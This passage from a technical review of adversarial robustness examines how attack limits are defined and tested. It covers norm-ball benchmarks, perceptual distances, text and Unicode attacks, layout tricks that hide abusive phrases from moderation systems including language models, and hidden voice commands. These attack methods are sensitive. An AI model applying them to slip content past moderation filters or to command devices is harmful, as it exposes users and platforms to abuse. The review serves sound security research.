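Tramèr and colleagues looked for such images among handwritten digits, using the L-infinity norm. For each of 100 digits, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it, staying within the ball. They also made 50 images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. An image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new digit.

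| Largest change to a pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Program succeeded | Hand-editing succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues used an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 for digits. Goodfellow's defence of norm balls requires an $\epsilon$ too small to turn one kind of object into another, and 0.3 is too large.

A mathematical guarantee does not prevent the problem, because it can ensure that a model's answer stays the same even where the correct answer changes. One of the models came with a correct proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its answer. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the human labellers' answers only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, they matched the human labellers' answers 12% of the time, about the same as guessing.

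Training for robustness made this failure more common. At a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images whose label had changed, and a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to regularities in the dataset that people don't rely on. For example, an 8 tends to have more bright pixels than other digits, and a small perturbation cannot change that count much, so a network can score well by relying on the count, even after someone has redrawn the digit.

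They chose digits because no other image dataset had models with strong robustness at large distances. Photographs have the same problem in principle. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture no more in L2 distance than adding faint random noise does. A model that must keep its label under every change of that size would therefore have to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

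### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy against AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that search inside a norm ball. In Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, the best CIFAR10 score is the 75.28% already mentioned. Bunzel also averaged the results over all the listed models and compared them with undefended ones:

| | CIFAR10, changes up to 8 | ImageNet, changes up to 4 |
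|---|---|---|
| Defended models | 98 | 30 |
| Average robust accuracy | 53.44% | 46.69% |
| Average accuracy on unaltered photographs | 87.49% | 73.12% |
| Same, for the best undefended model | 99.50% | 91.00% |
| Average loss compared with that model | 12.0 points | 17.9 points |
| Average loss compared with a similar undefended design | 7.6 points | 8.5 points |

The last row gives a better estimate of how much the defence itself reduces accuracy. Part of the larger gap arises because the best undefended models often use newer designs or more data, though a buyer choosing between real products would still face that full gap. The ten most robust ImageNet models do better than the average, with 77.94% accuracy on unaltered photographs, but are still 13 points below the best undefended model.

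The ranking also depends on the limit the organisers chose. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that changing this limit, $\epsilon$, changed the rank of nearly every defence. On CIFAR10 with the L2 norm, 17 defences moved by at least five places, and on ImageNet with the L-infinity norm, all ten models moved by at least two. They recommend plotting robust accuracy over the whole range of $\epsilon$, because the curves of two models can cross.

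Such a crossing appears in the results of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, the paper with the bird survey. Its method perturbs only the less important parts of each image during training, although the attacker in the test may change any pixel. The CIFAR10 results for one network design were:

| Training | Unaltered | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
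|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.6% | 37.5% | 5.6% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| Perturbing less important parts only | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |

On a leaderboard with a norm bound of 8, standard adversarial training would lead by nine points. At bounds of 1 and 2, where survey participants rarely noticed the changes, the two defences are almost level, and the newer one is more accurate on unaltered photographs. For anyone concerned with changes people can't see, the columns for 1 and 2 matter more than the last one.

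The undefended network is vulnerable even under a strict limit on the perturbation. A change of one level out of 255, the smallest an ordinary image file can store, cuts its accuracy from 93.6% to 37.5%.

### A ceiling near 90%

The best CIFAR10 score has risen slowly, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger models and more data would eventually bring it to 100%. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss under attack from the size of the network and the amount of data:

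$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ come from the fit, and $B$ and $E$ also vary with how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only $E$ remains. $E$ corresponded to a maximum accuracy of about 90%, even with perfect synthetic data.

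The law showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one point. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, a record at the time and about three points above the previous one. But they estimated that matching human performance by scale alone would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use.

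A formula fitted to past results could easily be wrong about the limit, so the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best model had misclassified. Three of the researchers labelled all 2,629 and marked each answer as high or low confidence, and the language model GPT-4 labelled them too. The three researchers then labelled the unaltered versions. Each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked images than on the originals.

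To estimate human accuracy on the whole test, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 images right, since the model had. This gave an average of 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the scaling law predicted. The figure implies that people correctly labelled about 64% of the images that had fooled the model:

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 0.637 \times 2{,}629}{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

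They classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one labeller gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most labellers made the same mistake, because the attack had in effect turned the image into one of a different animal or vehicle. The rest no longer clearly showed anything.

The human estimate comes from three people who worked on the project, and the assumption about the 7,371 images probably makes it too high. People also misread some of the unaltered versions, which can be hard to make out at 32 pixels wide, so the attack does not account for all of the missing 10%. The agreement with the scaling law is suggestive, but one small study cannot determine the ceiling to within a point or two.

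With a ceiling near 90%, a leaderboard score of 75.28% is closer to the best achievable score than it looks. A score well above 90% would be a warning sign, because the model would have to keep answering "horse" for pictures in which people now see something else. Tramèr and colleagues found this failure with digits. The ceiling may also vary between models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaziv and others in which images crafted against robust networks fooled people more easily than images crafted against ordinary ones. As models improve, attacks on them may therefore produce more invalid images.

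Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving the invalid images out of the score, which raises their model from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. But an invalid image shows only that one attack changed the photograph too much to preserve its label. A different change to the same photograph might fool the model and leave the label intact. The model's true score would still be 73.71% if such a change existed for all 727 photographs, and 80.98% if it existed for none, since all 727 would then count as correct. An attack constrained to preserve the label during its search would show where in this range the model falls.

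### Distances computed by neural networks

Some researchers have replaced the norm with a distance that better matches human vision. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS, which compares how a neural network responds to two images. The network processes each image, and the outputs of all its layers, after rescaling, form one long list of numbers $\phi(x)$. The distance is

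$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

The attacker then searches for the worst image within a fixed limit on $d$. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people recruited online how visible seven types of perturbation were, including norm-bounded noise and shifts in shape and colour. LPIPS matched people's judgements well across the types. The strongest attack under this limit cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Training against such attacks also made the model more robust to several kinds of perturbation that were not used in training.

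The drawback is that one neural network now measures how well another resists being fooled. The problem is clearest in what Laidlaw and colleagues call a self-bounded attack, where the network under attack also computes the distance. If faint noise greatly changes that network's internal responses to a picture, the distance is large and the test may rule the noisy picture out, even though no person could see the noise. A network that ignores colour has the opposite fault, because it computes a distance of zero between pictures that differ only in whether a shirt is red or green. Two models tested in this way also face different sets of allowed images, so their scores are not directly comparable.

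Using a separate, fixed network to measure distance makes the scores comparable. But that network misjudges some distances, and an attacker who optimises against it will tend to find those errors. The network agrees with people on seven known types of perturbation, but it may not agree with them on images that an attack has pushed towards the limit.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance which always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. One could use such a distance to label any new image by finding the nearest labelled example. A distance must meet this standard if it is meant to guarantee that the label stays the same, but not if it only measures how visible a change is.

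### Text that looks identical on screen

In ordinary text there is no equivalent of making every pixel slightly lighter. Replacing even one letter produces a visible change. But a computer stores text as a sequence of numeric codes, and different sequences can look the same on screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used this to attack language systems in four ways:

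- They inserted characters that take up no space on the screen.
- They replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a".
- They stored the characters in a different order and added control codes that make the screen show them in the usual one.
- They added extra characters followed by codes that delete them from the display.

A single change of this kind significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable systems, and three were enough to break most of them.

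These changes meet this tier's constraint far more exactly than any perturbation of a photograph, because a reader cannot tell two messages apart on the screen if they produce the same pixels. Look-alike letters are slightly less reliable, since some fonts draw them differently. Testers also don't need a proxy for human vision, because a program can display both versions and compare the pixels.

The defence is also simpler. A spam filter can delete invisible characters and convert look-alikes to a standard form before it classifies a message, or it can read the text from an image of the screen, as a person would. Deleting invisible characters needs some care, because Persian and several other languages use them legitimately. Photographs have no comparable clean-up step that would remove exactly what a person cannot see.

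### Errors close to every point

Image classifiers kept making errors on slightly perturbed images, which led some researchers to ask whether such errors are unavoidable. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem for which they could calculate the answer. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point belongs to.

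They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more, and it made no errors. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, pulling each step back onto the sphere so that every candidate was a legitimate data point with a known label. This search found errors. For points on the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 away, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

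The explanation lies in the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Choose any direction through the centre and measure how far random points lie along it. In $n$ dimensions, the typical distance from the middle is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 for $n = 500$. Almost the whole surface is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction one chooses. Now suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere. The arrangement that keeps these errors as far as possible from other points is to gather them in a single cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to reach down almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

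$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions this gives 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to roughly one in 600,000.

The bound holds for any classifier, regardless of training method, so on this dataset the only way to move errors much further from typical points is to make far fewer of them. With unlimited training data, a simpler network whose structure suited the problem learned a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples.

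Much of this may not apply to photographs, because the proof requires data spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs occupy a tiny, structured part of the space of possible images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) supports this objection with a variation on the sphere problem. If one class occupies a small region of a 100-dimensional sphere and the other is spread over the rest, the small class is easy to attack, but a simple classifier becomes quite robust when both classes occupy small regions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and considers it unlikely to explain real adversarial examples by itself.

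### What a high score supports

The best CIFAR10 result shows only that, for about 75% of the test photographs, the four attacks in AutoAttack found no way to make the model err by changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. A mathematical proof would show that no such change could make the model err on those photographs.

Neither version supports the claim that invisible changes cannot fool the model, because shifting an image by one pixel is invisible but falls outside the ball. To support a claim about human vision, the defender would also have to test such changes and show people a sample of the attacked images to check that they can't see the difference and still agree with the label. Even then, the claim would matter for security only if some attacker needed to hide the change from someone who has the original image.

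## Content-preserving perturbations: visible changes that keep the meaning

In this tier the attacker must start from a given input but may change it as visibly as they like. Gilmer and colleagues consider it the most restrictive tier that is easy to motivate with a real security problem, and they give two cases. In the first, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match, and an automated system shuts down any stream that matches the original broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture, film a television screen or place the match inside a larger background, and viewers will tolerate these changes as long as they can follow the fight. The second case is the harasser's photograph, where the person must remain recognisable.

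The pirate's viewers want the attack to succeed and will make an effort to help it, so the pirate can use changes that viewers have to undo for themselves. Gilmer and colleagues cite a report of pirates who got films past YouTube's copyright system by hiding them inside 360-degree videos. People who come across the harasser's photograph have no stake in the attack and will not spend a minute working out what it shows, so the harasser has fewer usable changes. The pirate's viewers also have no reason to report the stream, but some people who see the photograph may report it, and a network that acts on such reports can manage with a weaker filter.

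A visible change doesn't hurt the attacker's chances in either case. Nobody who sees the picture will reject it for having a thick border, so the attacker gains nothing by looking for a fainter change.

### Handwritten digits with altered backgrounds

Gilmer and colleagues tested how much protection the standard defences offer against such an attacker. They used the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which in 2018 was the best defence under the standard rules on MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. Many researchers had failed to break it by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues treated the classifier as an upload filter and the digits as photographs of a harasser's target. The attacker could change a digit in any way that left it clearly readable.

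Their first attack changed only the background. A program marked every pixel brighter than 0.7 as part of the pen stroke, along with every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of one. The attack could then set the remaining pixels to any value. The classifier's robust accuracy was 0%. For a photograph, an attacker could mark out the background by hand.

The second attack required no knowledge of the model or its training data. It drew a line at a random angle across the image, submitted the result and tried again if the classifier still gave the right answer. The median number of queries to find an error was six. If every line were equally likely to succeed, each would have an 11% to 13% chance, though some digits are surely easier to attack than others. Gilmer and colleagues relied on the design of the attacks to keep the digits readable and did not report having people label the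 altered images. A badly placed line might make a 1 look like a 7, so a few of the errors may not be real errors.

Training with a larger $\epsilon$ would not solve the problem. Turning a black background pixel white changes it by 1, the full length of the scale, so the ball would have to be large enough to contain every possible image. The standard rules break down well before that. Let $g$ be a plain grey square in which every pixel is 0.5. No pixel value is more than 0.5 away from grey, so for every image $x$,

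$$\|x - g\|_\infty \le 0.5$$

A model that was robust at $\epsilon = 0.5$ would have to classify the grey square as both a 3 and an 8, because the square lies in the balls around both digits. The same problem arises at limits below 0.5, since Tramèr and colleagues could redraw about a quarter of digits by hand as other digits within a limit of 0.3.

Limiting the L2 size of the change instead does not help, because a line across the whole picture changes more pixels than the short strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. Any L2 limit loose enough to allow the harmless line would also allow those strokes.

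### Rotation, translation and colour

Many attacks in this tier use one type of transformation with a few adjustable settings. Rotating and shifting a picture, for example, takes only an angle and two distances. Gilmer and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and others as evidence that even random transformations find errors effectively.

A family this small is much easier to test than a norm ball. Suppose the tester allows whole-degree rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 in each direction. That gives

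$$61 \times 7 \times 7 = 2{,}989$$

versions of each picture, and a program can try them all. The result is the exact robust accuracy for those versions, with no risk that a gradient search has missed the worst one. The tester does have to choose the limits with the content in mind, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

Colour changes need even fewer settings. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* describes each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and value (brightness). The attack adds the same amount $\delta_H$ to the hue of every pixel and the same amount $\delta_S$ to the saturation, and leaves the brightness alone:

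$$x_H' = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S' = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad x_V' = x_V$$

Changing each pixel separately would produce visible noise, but a uniform shift gives a smooth picture of, say, a purple frog. The method relies on research showing that people name objects by their shape more than by their colour. The attack draws random shifts until the model errs or 1,000 tries have failed, and it allows larger changes in saturation as it goes on. The results on CIFAR10 were:

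| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under colour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, undefended | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained on colour-shifted images as well | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first random change of hue made the undefended network misclassify more than 14% of the images. Training against small perturbations raised accuracy on colour-shifted images by less than three percentage points. Training on colour shifts helped a great deal, but according to the paper, the resulting network is probably still vulnerable to other kinds of edit.

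The paper shows sample pictures but reports no experiment on whether people still recognise the objects. People probably can recognise the CIFAR10 objects, because a green horse is still a horse. In other tasks, colour is part of the content. If a model has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, changing the hue can change the right answer.

### Copies of a known file

A copyright system, unlike an image classifier, checks whether an upload is a copy of a known work. Platforms search for known illegal pictures in a similar way. Comparing files byte by byte would fail as soon as someone re-saved the picture, so these systems can use a perceptual hash, a short code that changes only slightly when the picture does.

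A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. Two pictures match if their 64-bit codes differ in at most $t$ places. Faint random noise averages out within each square, so it changes few bits. But a white border one square thick covers 28 of the 64 squares and sets all their bits to 1. If half of those bits were 0 before, 14 change. More bits will change in the middle, where the shrunken picture no longer lines up with its old squares.

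The defender could raise $t$, at the price of more false matches. If the bits of unrelated pictures were independent coin flips, the chance that two such pictures match would be

$$2^{-64} \sum_{i=0}^{t} \binom{64}{i}$$

A platform that compares a million uploads with a million known pictures makes $10^{12}$ comparisons. It should expect less than one false match with $t = 5$ but about 3.5 million with $t = 14$. Practical systems use better codes than this one, but reducing missed copies still increases false matches. A defender can also compute codes for several crops of each upload, which handles added borders but not transformations that nobody anticipated.

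Gilmer and colleagues report that pirates do use large, obvious changes of this kind, but not how often the changes succeed. Any success rate would apply only to one system at one threshold.

### Edits called "unrestricted"

Newer attacks make more elaborate edits. Some recolour a wall or clothing in a plausible shade and leave skin and sky unchanged. Others use a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step. The attacker converts the original image into the model's compact internal representation, alters that representation, and uses the model to turn it back into an image.

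Papers on these attacks usually call them "unrestricted", which suggests that the attacker may submit anything. In fact the word only means that no norm limits the change to the pixels. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, collected the properties that this literature expects of an unrestricted adversarial example and turned them into a definition with three conditions:

- People give the altered image $x'$ the same class label as the original $x$.
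- The model, which classified $x$ correctly, gets $x'$ wrong.
- People rate $x'$ as about equally likely to be unmodified as real images, within a tolerance $\Delta$.

The third condition does not belong in the content-preserving tier. Raters judge each picture without seeing its original, so the condition resembles the one for non-suspicious inputs. The definition is close to the overlap of $C(x_0)$ and $N$, which is smaller than either set and far smaller than the unconstrained set $U$. A claim of robustness to "unrestricted" attacks may therefore not cover a picture with a thick border.

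Fazlija and colleagues then tested whether six published attacks meet the third condition. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Participants had first passed tests of colour vision and comprehension, and the study included hidden attention checks.

The usual statistical test looks for a difference between two groups, but failing to find one does not show that the groups are alike. A study with only five participants would rarely find a difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore reversed the burden of proof with an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by less than 0.2. All six attacks failed. The success rates in the table are against an adversarially trained network, on ImageNet photographs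 that it had classified correctly with high confidence:

| Attack | Method | Success against the model | Average rating of altered images | Gap from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Uniform colour shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolouring of regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolouring of regions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 2.39 |
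| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 1.87 |

SemAdv is the colour shift from *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, which described its images as natural-looking. Even for AdvPP, the least noticeable of the six, the gap was more than five times the permitted size.

These failures do not matter to the pirate or the harasser. They would probably choose NCF if it preserved the content, because it fooled the model most often, even though it altered the pictures most noticeably. The study does not show whether it did, because participants rated only how modified the pictures looked.

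The first condition of the definition is also too weak for this tier, because it only requires the same class label. Fazlija and colleagues observe that ACA produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. An altered photograph of a lizard may show a different lizard. A harasser who used such an attack might end up with a photograph of someone other than the target.

Automated measures of image quality did not reproduce the human ratings. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them, NCF scored best, although people had found it the most visibly altered. The language model GPT-4o did better as a first screen, but it recognised only 29% of the AdvPP images as modified. Screening with GPT-4o would cost at most about $5 per attack, compared with about £215 for a study with people.

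### Words that change and meanings that should not

For text, the content is usually what the words mean. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, built on the taxonomy of Gilmer and colleagues and separated four constraints that an attack on text might have to meet:

- Semantics: the new text means the same as the old one.
- Grammaticality: the changes introduce no grammatical errors.
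- Overlap: the new text shares most of its characters with the old one, for example because the attacker may change only a few letters.
- Non-suspicion: a reader does not suspect that anyone has altered the text.

A content-preserving perturbation must keep the original meaning, but it doesn't always need correct grammar. A student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs both, while someone who distributes a pirated book needs only the meaning, because its readers know that the copy is illegal and just want to understand it.

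Morris and colleagues tested whether two leading attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserve meaning as intended. Both attacks replace words with synonyms until a classifier errs. The researchers asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Some earlier studies had asked how "similar" the original and altered texts were, but people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words.

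TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic" to "sappy" in one film review, and the classifier's label went from positive to negative. This counted as a successful attack, but a review that calls a film baffling and sappy is arguably negative, so the test penalised the model for changing its label when the meaning had changed. Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite mistake with digits, where the standard test counted models as robust for keeping a label that had become wrong.

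TextFooler uses proxies for meaning. It represents words and sentences as lists of numbers and accepts a replacement only if the new list is close enough to the old one. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, on a scale whose maximum is 1, and set the minimum between whole sentences at 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. The attack's success against BERT, a widely used language model, then collapsed:

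| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (logical relation of two sentences) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied text) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

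The content-preserving tier does not require good grammar, so the grammar checker is stricter than necessary here, but removing it raised the success rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset. Removing the limit on word similarity raised the rate by 42 to 73 points, so most of the original successes depended on replacements that were too different from the original word.

The low success rates still do not show that BERT is robust in this tier. A similarity limit of 0.98 also rejects many sentences that mean the same thing in different words, and the attack never tries to rephrase a whole sentence. An attacker who can use any paraphrase could succeed much more often.

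Loose constraints can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's because it accepted worse replacements, not because it searched more effectively. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, although it needed over 40 times as many queries.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, avoid synonym substitutions, citing a study in which 56.5% of these attacks changed the meaning. They alter single characters instead, since readers can usually understand text despite a typo. Changing one letter can still produce a different word, such as "car" from "cat", so they also require that no change introduce a new English word.

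When they trained CLIP, a model that links pictures with captions, to resist such edits without this rule, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Training with the rule lowered it much less, probably because without the rule the model learns to treat captions with different meanings as equivalent. Training with the rule also raised accuracy on news articles with one altered character from 44.5% to 63.3%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not apply the rule in that test, so a few of the remaining errors may involve articles whose meaning had changed.

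### Messages that readers see and filters miss

Besides synonym attacks, which change the words and try to keep the meaning, an attacker can keep the words and change how they look on the page. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, hid short abusive phrases inside harmless reviews and used layout and formatting to make the phrases stand out. A reader notices the abusive phrase, but a moderation system that processes the text as one sequence of words receives mostly harmless text, such as praise for a hotel. Invisible characters and look-alike letters exploit a similar gap between the displayed text and its encoding, but with these layout and formatting changes, anyone can see that the text is odd.

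Yang and colleagues measured human understanding before they attacked any system. In the first round, 120 people compared pairs of texts and chose the one in which the harmful phrase was easier to recognise, which reduced 108 designs to 21. In the second round, 250 people read texts in these designs on their phones and typed out any harmful words they found. The typed answers showed that some participants who claimed to have recognised the whole phrase had found only a word or two. Averaged over all designs, participants said they had fully recognised the phrase 83% of the time, and the researchers confirmed 80%.

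When testing a single submission per phrase, Yang and colleagues used the most recognisable design, which 92% of readers understood. Across five kinds of abuse, ten moderation systems caught between 45% and 100% of the undisguised phrases, depending on the system and the kind of abuse, but at most 17% of the disguised ones. An attacker who could try three designs reduced detection to below 1% on all thirteen systems in the wider test, while over 86% of readers still recognised the phrase. The systems included commercial moderation services and older general models such as GPT-4o.

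The study's participants knew they were looking for harmful content, so people who are casually scrolling would probably notice less. In control surveys with only harmless texts, participants reported harm about 3% of the time, so they were not simply guessing. The harmless filler accounts for much of the evasion. On one commercial service, mixing the phrase into a review without any formatting evaded detection about 70% of the time, and formatting raised this to 99%. Formatting also helps readers find the phrase, which the attacker needs as much as evasion.

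Yang and colleagues found that simple fixes were not enough, because stripping out colour and other formatting leaves some designs intact and instructions warning a language model about the trick do not generalise well. They recommend training detectors on such texts or building the relevant transformations into the model, which requires access to its internals.

### Measuring robustness when any visible change is allowed

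No program can list all the changes that preserve a picture's content, so a tester cannot search all of $C(x_0)$. Gilmer and colleagues suggest building up families of transformations that people agree preserve the content, such as rotations, colour shifts, borders and drawn lines. The defender leaves at least one family out of training and measures the model's error on it, using that family as a stand-in for new transformations a real attacker will devise.

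Unlike a search for the worst case, testing with random changes gives a result that does not depend on how well an optimisation algorithm works. That dependence made many norm-ball defences look stronger than they were. But random changes usually affect a model less than optimised ones, so a low error rate does not rule out a skilled attacker. A high error rate means that even an attacker with no expertise could succeed, for example by drawing random lines. The tester should report the number of tries per input and give results for each family separately, because the attacker will choose the family that works best.

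People then need to check a sample of the successful attacks. Let $s$ be the share of starting points for which the attack found an error, and $v$ the share of those errors in which people confirm that the content survived. The share of starting points that are truly vulnerable is then at least

$$s \times v$$

If an attack succeeds on 40% of photographs and people can still recognise the person in 75% of those, at least 30% of the photographs are vulnerable. The true figure may be higher, because a different change might have worked on the others. The same calculation gives a rough figure for the typographic attack. A single submission evaded detection 83% of the time on the system and kind of abuse where it was least successful, and 92% of readers understood the design. If evasion and comprehension are independent, about 77% of submissions would both pass the filter and be understood by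 a given reader.

Tests with human participants have to ask about what the attacker needs to preserve. For a harasser's photograph, participants should be able to pick out the right person from several similar faces, not just see that the photograph shows a person. They should see the altered version before the original, because someone who has just looked at the original will recognise things in the copy that a stranger would miss. The time allowed should depend on the audience. A stranger may glance at a photograph for a second, while someone watching a pirated boxing match is willing to spend a minute adjusting the picture.

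## Non-suspicious inputs: what an observer would take for real

An attacker in this tier can build an input from scratch and only has to avoid alarming a person who sees or hears it. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, an attacker wants to trick a voice assistant, such as an Amazon Echo, into switching off a security system or buying something. The attacker hides the command in a sound that seems harmless to the people in the room, such as a voicemail message or a television advertisement.

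Gilmer and colleagues admit that the example works only if someone is in the room listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind the assistant announcing a purchase has little reason to disguise the order.

### Who is watching

As with indistinguishable changes, whether an input passes depends on how long observers look and what they know. Here a tester also has to say who the observers are and what they can do. Another case from Gilmer and colleagues shows why. A group of people banned from a site want to get any one member inside, past cameras that compare every face with a blacklist. The guards who patrol the site don't know the banned faces, but they make sure everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The group can therefore use any disguise that still looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. A balaclava might defeat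 the cameras, but the guards would stop anyone wearing one.

Without the guards, a balaclava works as well as the most lifelike mask. The attack is unconstrained, even though the cameras, the software and the blacklist have not changed.

An observer who cannot intervene makes little difference either. If a listener realises that a strange noise was a command only after the voice assistant has unlocked the door, it is too late to keep a burglar out. The listener's suspicion matters only if they can still stop or undo the command, or if the attacker fears being identified later.

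### Sounds that only the device understands

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) distorted spoken commands until people struggled to understand them but speech recognition software still could. In their black-box test, they played three commands to two smartphones about three metres away, with background noise. They also paid people online to transcribe the recordings.

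| Command | Phones, plain | Phones, distorted | People, plain | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The last row shows why attackers and testers are poor judges of their own work. The researchers believed their distorted "call 911" was unintelligible, but they already knew the words. The transcribers could replay each recording and earned a bonus for every correct answer, so people who hear a command once at home would probably understand less.

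Carlini and colleagues did much better when they had full knowledge of the recogniser, an open-source system called CMU Sphinx. Sphinx recognised one of these commands in 82 of 100 playings from half a metre away. Only one of 377 human transcriptions of such commands captured the meaning, compared with 74% of transcriptions of ordinary speech. Preparing a single command took 32 hours, but the attacker could then reuse the recording on the same loudspeaker.

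In a further test, Carlini and colleagues placed a distorted command between two phrases spoken by a person and asked listeners to transcribe the recording. Only 24% tried to transcribe the command, so most apparently took it for noise. This meets the researchers' own constraint that people should not recognise the sound as speech. The non-suspicious tier requires more, because a sound that people can't understand may still alarm them. The commands sounded like white noise, which nobody would notice in a busy café but which might well make someone in a quiet kitchen look up.

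The alternative is to hide the command in a recording that sounds normal. *Audio Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 paper, showed that an attacker can alter any recording so that DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech, outputs any phrase the attacker chooses. The paper reports that the altered waveform is over 99.9% similar to the original. The original can be music, and the attacker can also make the software transcribe real speech as silence.

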